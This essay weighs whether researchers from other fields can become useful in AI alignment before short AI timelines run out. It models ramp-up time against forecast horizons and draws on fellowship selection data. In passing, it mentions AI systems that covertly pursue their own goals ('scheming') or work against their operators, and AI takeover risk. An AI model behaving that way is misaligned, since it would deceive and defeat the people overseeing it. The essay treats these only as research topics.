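# How long researchers from other fields take to become useful in AI alignment, and whether short timelines make recruiting them a poor bet

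## The argument that short timelines leave no time to retrain

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. People with research training in other fields, such as philosophy, economics, neuroscience and mathematics, sometimes consider moving into it. A common argument against such moves is that these people need years to become useful, and AI may match or surpass human researchers within a few years, so their work will come too late to matter.

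Suppose a tenured philosopher is deciding in December 2026 whether to leave her post for alignment research. She has written on intention and practical reasoning for fifteen years and has never trained a neural network. If she needs three years to become productive, she will be ready at the end of 2029. Several prominent forecasters now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, that will happen at least two years before she is ready.

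Her question is a practical one, because philosophers already hold such jobs. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who work on the behaviour and character of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, and Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality. The appointments show that companies want philosophers, but they are weaker evidence that a philosopher can become useful quickly, because Askell worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2021 and Carlsmith spent seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* also reports a remark by Lila Shroff of The Atlantic that the careful thought of philosophy is at odds with AI's frenetic pace.

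### What the work is, and what the clock measures

Alignment research includes several quite different jobs. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to find out how it arrives at its answers. Others build evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure or temptation. Some design training methods, ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, or safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators. Theorists study the mathematics of goal-directed systems and conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for a system to do as its users intend. Others write the principles that a model should follow, which is the job closest to what Askell and Carlsmith do.

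The experimental jobs require machine-learning fluency, the ability to design, run and interpret experiments on neural networks without constant help, which the philosopher lacks. Her ramp-up time runs from when she starts working on alignment until her output is worth more than the help she needs to produce it. That threshold is stricter than getting hired. It also differs from producing a first result that others in the field use, which she might do long before she could work unaided.

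In this field, "timelines" are a person's probability distribution over when AI will match or surpass human researchers. The argument depends on a slightly different quantity, the horizon, which is the time left in which additional human research can still affect the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes several dates that people run together, including when some AI system has a given capability, when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change how things play out. Forecasters mostly publish the first of these. The horizon might extend past that date if companies build a superhuman researcher and people still have months or years to decide what to do with it. It might also end sooner if the decisions that matter are already fixed by then.

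### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. **Entrants need years.** An entrant here is anyone with research training in another discipline who starts working on alignment. The best evidence is the record of people who have made the move, along with studies of what happens to scientists in general when they change fields. AI tools that explain, code and check could shorten the learning, so old records may overstate it.
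2. **The horizon is a few years.** Forecasts bear on this directly, though they disagree, and all of them depend on whether governments or companies choose to slow development.
3. **Output before the end of ramp-up is worth little.** Contributions that need little or no machine-learning fluency would count against it, because an entrant could make them while still learning the rest, or without ever learning it.
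4. **Nothing of value outlasts the horizon.** If AI researchers can pick up a half-finished research programme and complete it, then work that is incomplete when they arrive still has a use.
5. **The same effort could recruit someone faster.** Mentors' hours are scarce, and a mentor who spends them on a philosopher cannot spend them on a machine-learning engineer. What teaching costs bears on this, as does whether the engineer could do the philosopher's work at all.

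To show that a slow recruit is a poor bet, the argument needs its last premise, the comparison with other recruits, which its advocates rarely spell out. If the other premises are true but this one is false, recruiting the philosopher yields little, but a funder with no better use for the money might still pay for her. Even if she would be productive in a year, a funder could pass her over for someone who needs a month. The philosopher herself would instead compare retraining with her present career and whatever good she does there.

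The premises about learning time and the horizon also have to be judged together, because each number matters only relative to the other (a formula for a recruit's value makes the relation exact). Three years of learning is too long if the horizon is two years but tolerable if it is fifteen.

### Who has argued it

The argument appears mostly in career advice and in debates about where to put money. By 2022, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, were debating the delays in movement-building. Attracting people helps only once they do something useful, so if the danger is close, the delay leaves them little or no time to contribute.

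A commenter on a post by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that whole fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. This is a weak argument against recruiting individuals. A field can take decades to settle its methods while people in it produce useful results from the first year, and a newcomer to alignment in 2026 can use the tools and results of earlier researchers. It is a stronger argument against the hope that a large influx of scholars could turn alignment into a settled science before powerful AI arrives.

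*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* makes a similar argument about doctorates. It says a PhD takes three to seven years depending on the country, which is long if timelines might be short, and suggests direct work to anyone who mainly wants skills or credentials. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the time it takes to write academic papers also puts off researchers already in AI safety whose timelines are shrinking.

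The most careful exchange is also about doctorates. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) drew on experience as an adviser at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and began by warning against treating a median forecast as a date. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. But its forecasters also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it already had. If work done after AGI is worth nothing, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or about 45%, of a career's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the remaining work more than about 2.2 times as valuable.

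Lawsen qualified that calculation, noting that such forecasts are unreliable, which is a reason to spread the probability more widely, and that doctoral students produce research while they learn. One person objected that the calculation treats all years before AGI as equally valuable. The safety community was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so early work had more people to build on it. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten. Lawsen answered that people who work shortly before AGI can see much better what it will look like, and that experienced research leads may become more valuable as many juniors who need direction join the field. That last point seems to favour a senior scholar over a student, but it is unclear how far it applies to someone whose seniority is in another subject.

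The 45% figure is out of date. Anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts of late 2026 would assign a probability far below 41% to a date six years away, and the same calculation would then give a much smaller fraction.

Another criticism does not depend on timelines. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* examines mid-career moves and finds that it can be rational for someone who highly values direct impact to attempt a move that will probably fail. But the attempt may not be best for the field. When many people compete for a role, one more candidate can add less than it seems, because someone else might have done the job.

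On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* maintains that the field needs more people of nearly every kind, because the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in money and staff. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd says that people with no background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, and mentions a need for economists and historians. His estimate is a good answer to the view that all useful work lies years away, but it does not cover alignment research, and a person can enter a role long before becoming good at it. Some people in the field have recently made a more pessimistic claim, that many newcomers will never catch up with AI systems in research ability.

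### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. On the 5th, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that Anthropic was making progress roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

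They used several methods to reach the 2027 date. Their model, restricted to runs that match their reading of METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A straight-line projection of research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop unpromising ones, gives July or September 2027. Projecting the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.

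The forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who accepts their reasoning should therefore leave some probability that governments or companies will act on it, in which case the philosopher would have longer to retrain.

Other forecasters expect later dates. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have changed their forecasts too much in response to METR's report. One reason is that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Another is that AI may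 speed up researchers less than some of them report. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff reported working up to twelve times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep the latest models instead of an older one, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

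Tadepalli also points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which leaves open whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often expect the shortage of data from other domains to hold it back. If they are right, someone who runs standard experiments could have less time to contribute than someone whose work rests on judgement that is hard to test, so the point matters more to a philosopher than to an engineer. This is an inference from an unsettled dispute, and it would be rash to plan a career around it.

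Evidence from inside other companies also points to a slower pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data showed only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. It puts the consensus timeline, even among people worried about extreme risks, at a few years, not a few months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

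The recent forecasting record, however, gives little support to doubts about short timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

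A short horizon is plausible, and the case for it is a good deal stronger than it was a year ago, but it is still a claim about probabilities, and forecasters revise those often. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from around 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. The project plans to revise its dates every quarter, so a philosopher who spends three years retraining would see about a dozen revisions. thezvi draws a rule from the uncertainty that counts against both sides of the argument: a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails, with no fallback, when the crucial events come later.

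## How ramp-up time and the time remaining set a recruit's value

A recruit contributes only between the end of ramp-up and the horizon. Let r be the ramp-up time and T the horizon, both in years from today, and let p be the value of one year's work after ramp-up. A first estimate of the recruit's value is then

value = p × max(0, T − r) − c

where c is the cost of supervision, which the examples below set to zero. The max(0, T − r) term means that someone who is still learning when the horizon arrives contributes nothing. The model is only an illustration, with invented inputs. It assumes that output jumps from nothing to p on the day ramp-up ends, that a year's work has the same value whenever it happens, and that work left unfinished at the horizon has no use.

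### Two recruits

Recruit A is a machine-learning engineer who needs six months of ramp-up and then produces one unit of useful research a year. Recruit B is the philosopher, who needs three years and then produces 1.5 units a year, perhaps because she can do work that few engineers can.

If everyone knew that the horizon was T years, A would be worth T − 0.5 and B would be worth 1.5 × (T − 3). Both are worth 7.5 at eight years, and B is worth more only if the horizon is longer. With six years left, B is worth 4.5 and A is worth 5.5. With three years left, B is worth nothing.

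Nobody knows the horizon, though. The simplest way to put uncertainty into the model is to give the horizon the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. T then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is μ, the chance that the horizon is still ahead after t years is e^(−t/μ), and a recruit's expected value is

expected value = p × μ × e^(−r/μ)

The last factor is the chance of finishing ramp-up in time. The middle factor, μ, is the average time left after ramp-up, which under this assumption is the same however long the recruit has spent learning. The two recruits are equally valuable when μ is 2.5 / ln(1.5), or about 6.2 years, where 2.5 is the difference in their ramp-up times in years and 1.5 is the ratio of their outputs.

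| Mean horizon (years) | A (ramp-up 0.5 years) | B (ramp-up 3 years) | B if her ramp-up were 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 1.66 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 5.52 | 5.46 | 7.62 |
| 10 | 9.51 | 11.11 | 13.57 |

Uncertainty about when the horizon arrives raises B's value a lot and A's very little. If the horizon is exactly three years away, A is worth 2.5 units and B nothing. If it is three years away on average, A is worth 2.54 and B 1.66. B has a 37% chance of finishing her ramp-up in time, and if she does, she can expect three more years at 1.5 units each. Her contribution can't fall below zero if the horizon comes early, but it grows by 1.5 units for each extra year if the horizon comes late. A has time to become productive in most cases, so A's losses from early horizons roughly cancel the gains from late ones.

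The last column matters more for the rest of the argument. Cutting B's ramp-up from three years to one lowers her break-even mean to about 1.2 years. At a mean of three years, the cut has the same effect as nearly doubling her output. If her ramp-up stays at three years, she has to be 2.3 times as productive as A to match A's value at a mean of three years, and 5.3 times as productive at a mean of 1.5 years. The shortest forecasts of late 2026 fall near the top row of the table or above it, where only a short ramp-up or a very large advantage in output can make B as valuable as A.

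### How much rests on a late horizon

At a mean of three years, about a third of B's value comes from the 4% of cases in which the horizon is more than ten years away, compared with less than a fifth of A's. The case for B therefore depends heavily on how likely very late horizons are, and assuming a constant yearly chance could easily make that estimate wrong.

Assuming a constant yearly chance may make long horizons too likely. If AI companies are closing in on a target, the chance of reaching it should rise from year to year, and faster if AI is speeding up AI research. Suppose instead that the horizon is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next six years and cannot fall later. The mean is still three years and A is still worth about 2.5, but B drops from 1.66 to 1.13. For forecasts of this shape, the break-even mean is about 7.1 years.

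Some published forecasts point the other way. If the yearly chance were constant, the 90th percentile would be 3.3 times as far away as the median. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for an AI coder so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030, about 2.9 times as far away. Halstead's dates were January 2029 and January 2050, a ratio of about ten, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070, a ratio of about 13. One possible explanation for such long tails is that several uneventful years would suggest that current methods lack something, so the yearly chance would fall. These forecasts date from August, before all three forecasters moved their medians so sharply. When Lifland and colleagues checked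 their August model in November, they found that even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now inferred. That miss is a reason to keep distributions wide at both ends.

A long tail can matter a lot. If there is an 80% chance that the horizon is two years away and a 20% chance that it is twenty, A and B are worth the same, 5.1 units each, even though B will most likely contribute nothing. But part of a tail like Lifland's adds nothing to B's value, because a scholar who retires in 2050 won't contribute in the years between then and a horizon in 2070.

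The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast gives slow projects much better odds. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from early 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. The 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Ord lists "a major career change" and a PhD among the actions that can be very valuable, but only after some years. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If transformative AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it came, and the average wait were three years, the book would keep 19%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines,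 because the best option is often several times better than the next. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord keeps the 2038 median but cannot rule out transformative AI in nine months. The decision to hire B could therefore depend on whether one accepts Ord's forecast or Kokotajlo's, even if the arithmetic is not in dispute.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Ramp-up is defined as ending when an entrant starts to produce more than the help she uses, so assuming that she reaches full output that day overstates her value. If B needs two more years to climb steadily to 1.5 units a year, her value when the mean time remaining is three years falls from 1.66 to 1.21. She might also do some useful work during ramp-up, on problems close to her old field, where she needs little help. To match A's value, that work would have to be worth about 70% of A's yearly output throughout B's three years of ramp-up.

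Some entrants never become productive. If B has a 70% chance of success and A a 90% chance, the break-even mean rises from 6.2 years to about 16. If A is certain to succeed and B's chance is below two-thirds, B's expected yearly output is lower than A's, so she is worth less than A at every horizon. For a slow recruit with only a modest advantage in output, the risk of failure matters more than any disagreement about the forecast's shape. The risk might matter less if failure shows early, since the recruit could then leave after a few months and free her mentor for someone else.

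If later researchers build on early work and the field grows by 40% a year, as Lawsen's critic supposed, each year of delay might divide the value of a piece of work by 1.4. This has the same effect in the formula as shortening the horizon, so a mean horizon of three years becomes equivalent to one of about 1.5 years, and B is worth less than a third as much as A.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that some work is worth more when done early and some when done late. Correcting a field's course, training people and attracting newcomers are worth more early. The same may be true of research that has to go through many stages in sequence. Specific research done long before a danger arrives may address the wrong problem, and Ord thought it plausible that it had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Experts at the time gave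 human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040, so Ord favoured training and growth first and direct research afterwards. If human-level AI is now a few years away, the same reasoning favours direct research now, and therefore people who can already do it.

B can gain from this if everyone knows when the decisive period is. If the horizon is five years and the final year counts five times as much as each of the others, B is worth 9 and A 8.5. The advantage disappears if the end has the same chance of coming each year, because nobody can tell which year is the last, so the bonus raises both recruits' values in the same proportion.

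The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there were a 20% chance that governments or companies would add five years to a horizon with a mean of three, A's value would rise from 2.54 to 3.53 and B's from 1.66 to 2.82, so B's value would go from 65% of A's to 80%. If B could make a slowdown more likely herself, the formula would leave out most of her value, because everyone working on the problem would gain the extra years.

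### Where one researcher can change more

Even a perfect forecast would not be enough to rank the two recruits, because the ranking also depends on how much a year's work counts at each horizon. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the horizon is one year away, a 30% chance that it is nine and a 10% chance that it is nineteen. If a year's work counts equally in all three cases, B is worth 5.1 and A 4.7. If it counts three times as much when the horizon is one year away, A becomes the better hire at 5.3, while B stays at 5.1 because she contributes nothing in that case.

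In this debate, "leverage" usually means the impact someone can expect to have given a particular timeline. A common view is that short timelines have more leverage, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill dispute this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 world, the current American leaders probably build the system, governments have prepared little, and progress afterwards is likely to be very fast. In the later worlds, people have had more time to prepare, but China is more likely to lead.

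Their main point is that lowering the risk of takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one. They multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future, which they estimate as the product of four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people manage to reflect well and reach bargains with others. Taylor's product is 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's is 0.044 and 0.068. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 world by Taylor's figures and 54% more by MacAskill's. Leaving aside how likely each world is, a person should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by at least that much more than in 2035.

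Whether someone meets that condition depends on what they have to offer. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately meet it. They doubt that funders do, because in the 2027 world good people are scarcer than money and there is little time to train and onboard new researchers. On longer timelines money can achieve more, and might pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Some work, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, improves the future if no takeover happens. Its value depends on the chance of avoiding a takeover, which they think is higher on longer timelines, so they tentatively advise people who do this work to focus on worlds like 2045.

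B cannot start immediately, so she would have no productive year in the 2027 world, however much a year of research counts there. If short timelines do have more leverage, that favours hiring A and gives B no reason to hurry into a three-year ramp-up. She could contribute in the 2035 and 2045 worlds, and preventing coups or improving public reasoning might suit a political philosopher or an economist better than running experiments would. But if money can buy AI researchers in large numbers by 2035, they will compete with her for the same work.

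The numbers behind the Forethought comparison are fragile. The note says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines higher. Although it names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the 2027 world, most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 in its figures comes from the terms for good values and good reflection. The term for values partly reflects milder concentrations of power, but Taylor describes the figures as "illegible guesses". Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note, though this error does not affect the comparison of 2027 with 2035.

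The condition is also harder to meet than the 29–54% figure suggests. From December 2026, a researcher who is ready today has one year of work before the end of 2027 and nine before the end of 2035. To reduce risk by 29–54% more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world, each year of work must count about 12 to 14 times as much there. Fast growth of the field could produce that large a difference. Suppose that risk falls with the logarithm of all the research done so far, so that each additional unit matters less as the total grows. If research grows by 25% a year, the top of the range that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, the total at the end of 2035 is about six times the total at the end of 2027, well short of the ratio the researcher needs. At 40% a year it is about 15 times as large, which is just enough. A has only half a productive year in the 2027 world, so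 A would need a factor of 22 to 26 and fails at both growth rates.

This calculation does not refute the case for short timelines, because it leaves out any extra risk in the 2027 world, which would lower the threshold. But it casts doubt on whether an engineer hired today should count as a 2027 hire. Most of A's expected work also falls in the worlds with longer timelines, where A and B are much more evenly matched.

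A funder with many posts to fill can hire for both short and long timelines. Clark, in *Import AI 405*, distinguishes "no regret" policies, which help no matter when powerful AI arrives, from measures that would look like serious mistakes if it came late, such as security so strict that it makes work inside AI labs miserable. Hiring A is close to a no-regret policy, while hiring B is a bet on having more time. As the funder hires more engineers like A, the best engineering projects get taken and each new engineer adds less, so at some point B becomes the better next hire even on fairly short timelines. How soon that happens depends on whether B needs the same mentors as the engineers, and for how long.

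## What entrants must learn and what it costs to teach them

The three-year ramp-up and the free supervision in the examples were invented. To become productive, the philosopher has to learn the basics of machine learning, practice running experiments, learn the alignment literature, develop research taste, and build the contacts and credibility that get a newcomer hired. Published estimates for some of these suggest that machine learning is one of the quicker parts.

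### Machine learning and experiments

*ML Safety Research Advice*, by GabeM, gives the shortest estimate, a 12-hour crash course. It allots five hours to building intuition, three to backpropagation (the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors) and four to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The course requires some coding, calculus and linear algebra, and should be followed by one or two classes and then projects. Twelve hours of study might prepare someone to follow a conversation about an experiment, but hardly to run one.

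*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives a fuller timetable for people who already know basic Python and some machine learning. It recommends spending at most a month on the basics, which include coding a small transformer from scratch and learning a few standard techniques well enough to implement them. In one exercise, the learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then records the average activity each set produces inside a small model. The learner adds the difference between the two averages to the small model's activity as it generates text, and checks whether the text becomes happier. The guide then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each, followed by more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks.

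On this timetable, a newcomer starts serious projects after about two months. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because teaching materials are plentiful, experiments need little computing power and results come quickly. Other kinds of alignment research may therefore take longer to enter.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, much of which dates from about 2023, gives a much wider range. Exceptionally talented people have moved in from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but others may need several years to build their skills. The article also reports a rough test from Google DeepMind, which would probably want to interview an engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is about two months of full-time work, but the test measures how fast someone works once trained and doesn't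 include the time spent learning.

All these figures are advice from experienced people, who did not time a group of newcomers. The nearest thing to a measurement is one engineer's log, *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, which records 453 hours on a project that began in 2023 and led to a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. That is about 11 weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 months. The engineer regrets most of that time and thinks the team should have published what it had after the first few months.

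### The literature, taste and a good reference

Entrants also have to learn the field's threat models, which are accounts of how AI systems could cause a catastrophe. For theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests spending perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 trying to come up with new ideas on it. At 40 hours a week, the total is half a week to five weeks per topic. This is advice too, and its tenfold range makes it a weak basis for a plan.

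MATS, a fellowship that pays newcomers to do research under a mentor for a few months, required its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 to rank AI risks, and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Years of earlier involvement in AI safety predicted shortlisting poorly. In a random pair of one shortlisted and one rejected applicant, the shortlisted one had been involved longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

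That is fairly good news for late entrants, since long involvement seems to matter little. But the risk score measures agreement with the field as well as knowledge of it. An economist who has read the same papers and thinks the field has its priorities wrong would also score badly.

Research taste is the hardest part to quantify, and Nanda gives no figure for it. He advises beginners to ignore taste at first and rely on a mentor's, because a researcher who chooses a project may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. This helps newcomers become useful sooner but takes up the mentor's time.

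Experience in the field does not produce much agreement about what good research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge research proposals written by a single AI model. Working alone, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, overall agreement was 49%, and it reached 68% only for judgements they made with strong confidence. Proposals from one model may be harder to tell apart than the ideas a real team chooses between.

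This may mean that an outsider's judgement is less of a handicap than it seems, because there is little consensus to catch up with. Or it may mean that taste takes more than four years to develop, which would be much worse for the philosopher. A mentor can, however, infer little about her taste from her weakness in engineering. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports on 393 applicants who evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with MATS's combined score for research, technical and soft skills. All of them had already passed a screen based on that combined score, which would weaken any correlation, but the result still suggests that the test and the screen measure different abilities.

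Credibility depends heavily on who vouches for the newcomer. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. The rate was 10.3% for applicants with an academic referee in the humanities, social sciences or policy, and 9.7% for those with one in a science outside AI. These are the closest available figures for philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and mathematicians, although a referee's discipline is only a rough guide to the applicant's. The rate for applicants with two referees of any kind was 11.5%, so a letter from a professor in another field did not visibly help.

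Part of the reason is that vetting strangers takes effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. For entrants without such connections, the usual way to earn a trusted reference is a fellowship. This adds about three months, plus any wait for the next intake, and applicants may be rejected.

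These estimates imply that a full-time newcomer who can already program could learn the basics, read up on one or two topics and get a reference from a recognised mentor in about half a year. This total is an inference, and it is optimistic because it assumes that the first application succeeds. If the philosopher does need three years, most of that time must go on learning to program, developing research taste and learning to work without help.

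### What the four disciplines bring

MATS screens applicants to its empirical track with a formula that gives less weight to research experience from other fields. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), research skills make up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counts for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS then multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

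If every score starts from zero, and the philosopher gets full marks for research and soft skills but none for technical execution, she gets 45% of the maximum. Earning half marks in each technical category would add 17.5 points, while turning her "distant" research record into a directly relevant one would add 20. A relevant project could therefore help her more than months of courses, if it persuaded MATS to reclassify her. These weights reflect MATS's judgement about whom to admit and don't measure how long anyone takes to learn.

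Philosophers can analyze arguments, notice when two people mean different things by "goal" or "deception", and write clearly about questions that no experiment will settle, of which alignment has many. But 80,000 Hours holds that technical research generally requires a quantitative background, and that even conceptual work tends to rely heavily on formal frameworks. A philosopher trained in logic or decision theory already has part of this background. The philosopher in the example may have very little of it, and will have to learn to program before starting Nanda's timetable.

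MATS's policy tracks don't appear to be an easier way in, even though they score analytical communication in place of technical execution, as MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) explains. Of the 445 people who selected the policy and strategy track, 17 (3.8%) received an offer, compared with 107 of the 1,683 (6.4%) who selected the empirical track. People could select several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

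Philosophers' training rewards them for defending a position against every objection, sometimes for decades. They may also have to unlearn this habit, since Nanda advises newcomers to abandon a project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising.

An economist usually knows the calculus, linear algebra and statistics that machine learning uses, and has written code to analyse data. Economists also have a developed theory of how a principal can get an agent with better information and different interests to act on the principal's behalf, a problem that resembles overseeing a capable AI system. They lack practice with neural networks and often don't know the threat models. The gap may be smaller for governance work. The people MATS interviewed about hiring in late 2025 said that technically strong candidates for governance roles often do not understand how government works, and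 that people learn this mostly by working there. An economist who has spent years in a finance ministry therefore has an advantage over most engineers.

The style of research may be a harder adjustment. Economists often build a study around a design they have defended in seminars before the main results come in. Nanda says interpretability researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, and should be comfortable without a plan. He suggests producing a new plot every few minutes if the experiments run fast enough.

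Of the four, a neuroscientist who already programs probably has the shortest route into experimental work. Neuroscientists know how to study a complicated network without being told how it works, and how to check whether a pattern of activity causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes interpretability as an attempt at a biology of AI, with one large advantage over the study of brains. Researchers can see every activation and connection in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists have to make do with probes and dissection. Someone used to scarce data will have to learn the standard techniques for transformers. They will also have to learn to plan less, because the careful planning that makes sense when each recording takes months to arrange mostly wastes time when a run takes two minutes.

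Experience with living subjects may also help entrants spot bad inferences. Transformer describes a paper that compares current research on "scheming" AI systems (systems that covertly pursue their own goals) with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. The paper warns that researchers in both cases may be inclined to read too much into suggestive behaviour. A scientist who knows that history could offer useful criticism long before becoming a fluent programmer.

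In principle, mathematicians have the clearest path. 80,000 Hours says people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science are probably a good fit for theoretical alignment research. As of 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does such work, was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creative people who had broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, had experience proving theorems, formalising concepts or designing algorithms, and had already thought a lot about alignment. A good mathematician might lack only the prior thought about alignment, which requires reading and reflection but no engineering.

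However, there are few such jobs. For experimental work, 80,000 Hours rates mathematics as much less important than programming and practical machine learning, and mathematics makes up just 7% of MATS's screening score. Interpretability is a partial exception. In a summary of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while mentors working on control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

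Mathematicians may also be drawn to the wrong problems. Nanda used to be excited about reverse-engineering a whole model into something people can understand, but now thinks this is basically doomed. Nanda thinks it is better to aim for partial, practical understanding, which will disappoint people who want guarantees.

Publishing habits slow down entrants from all four disciplines. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in such a fast-moving field. A scholar used to waiting a year or more for a journal's decision could finish a paper on models that nobody uses any more. Nanda says academics also commonly spend months reading papers before writing any code, and that newcomers who catch up through the literature often choose topics the field has already dropped.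 Some background reading is still worthwhile, since researchers in natural language processing complain that interpretability trainees keep reinventing their methods.

### Who pays for the teaching

Money is the easier cost to count. For its ten-week autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow, before housing, meals and travel.

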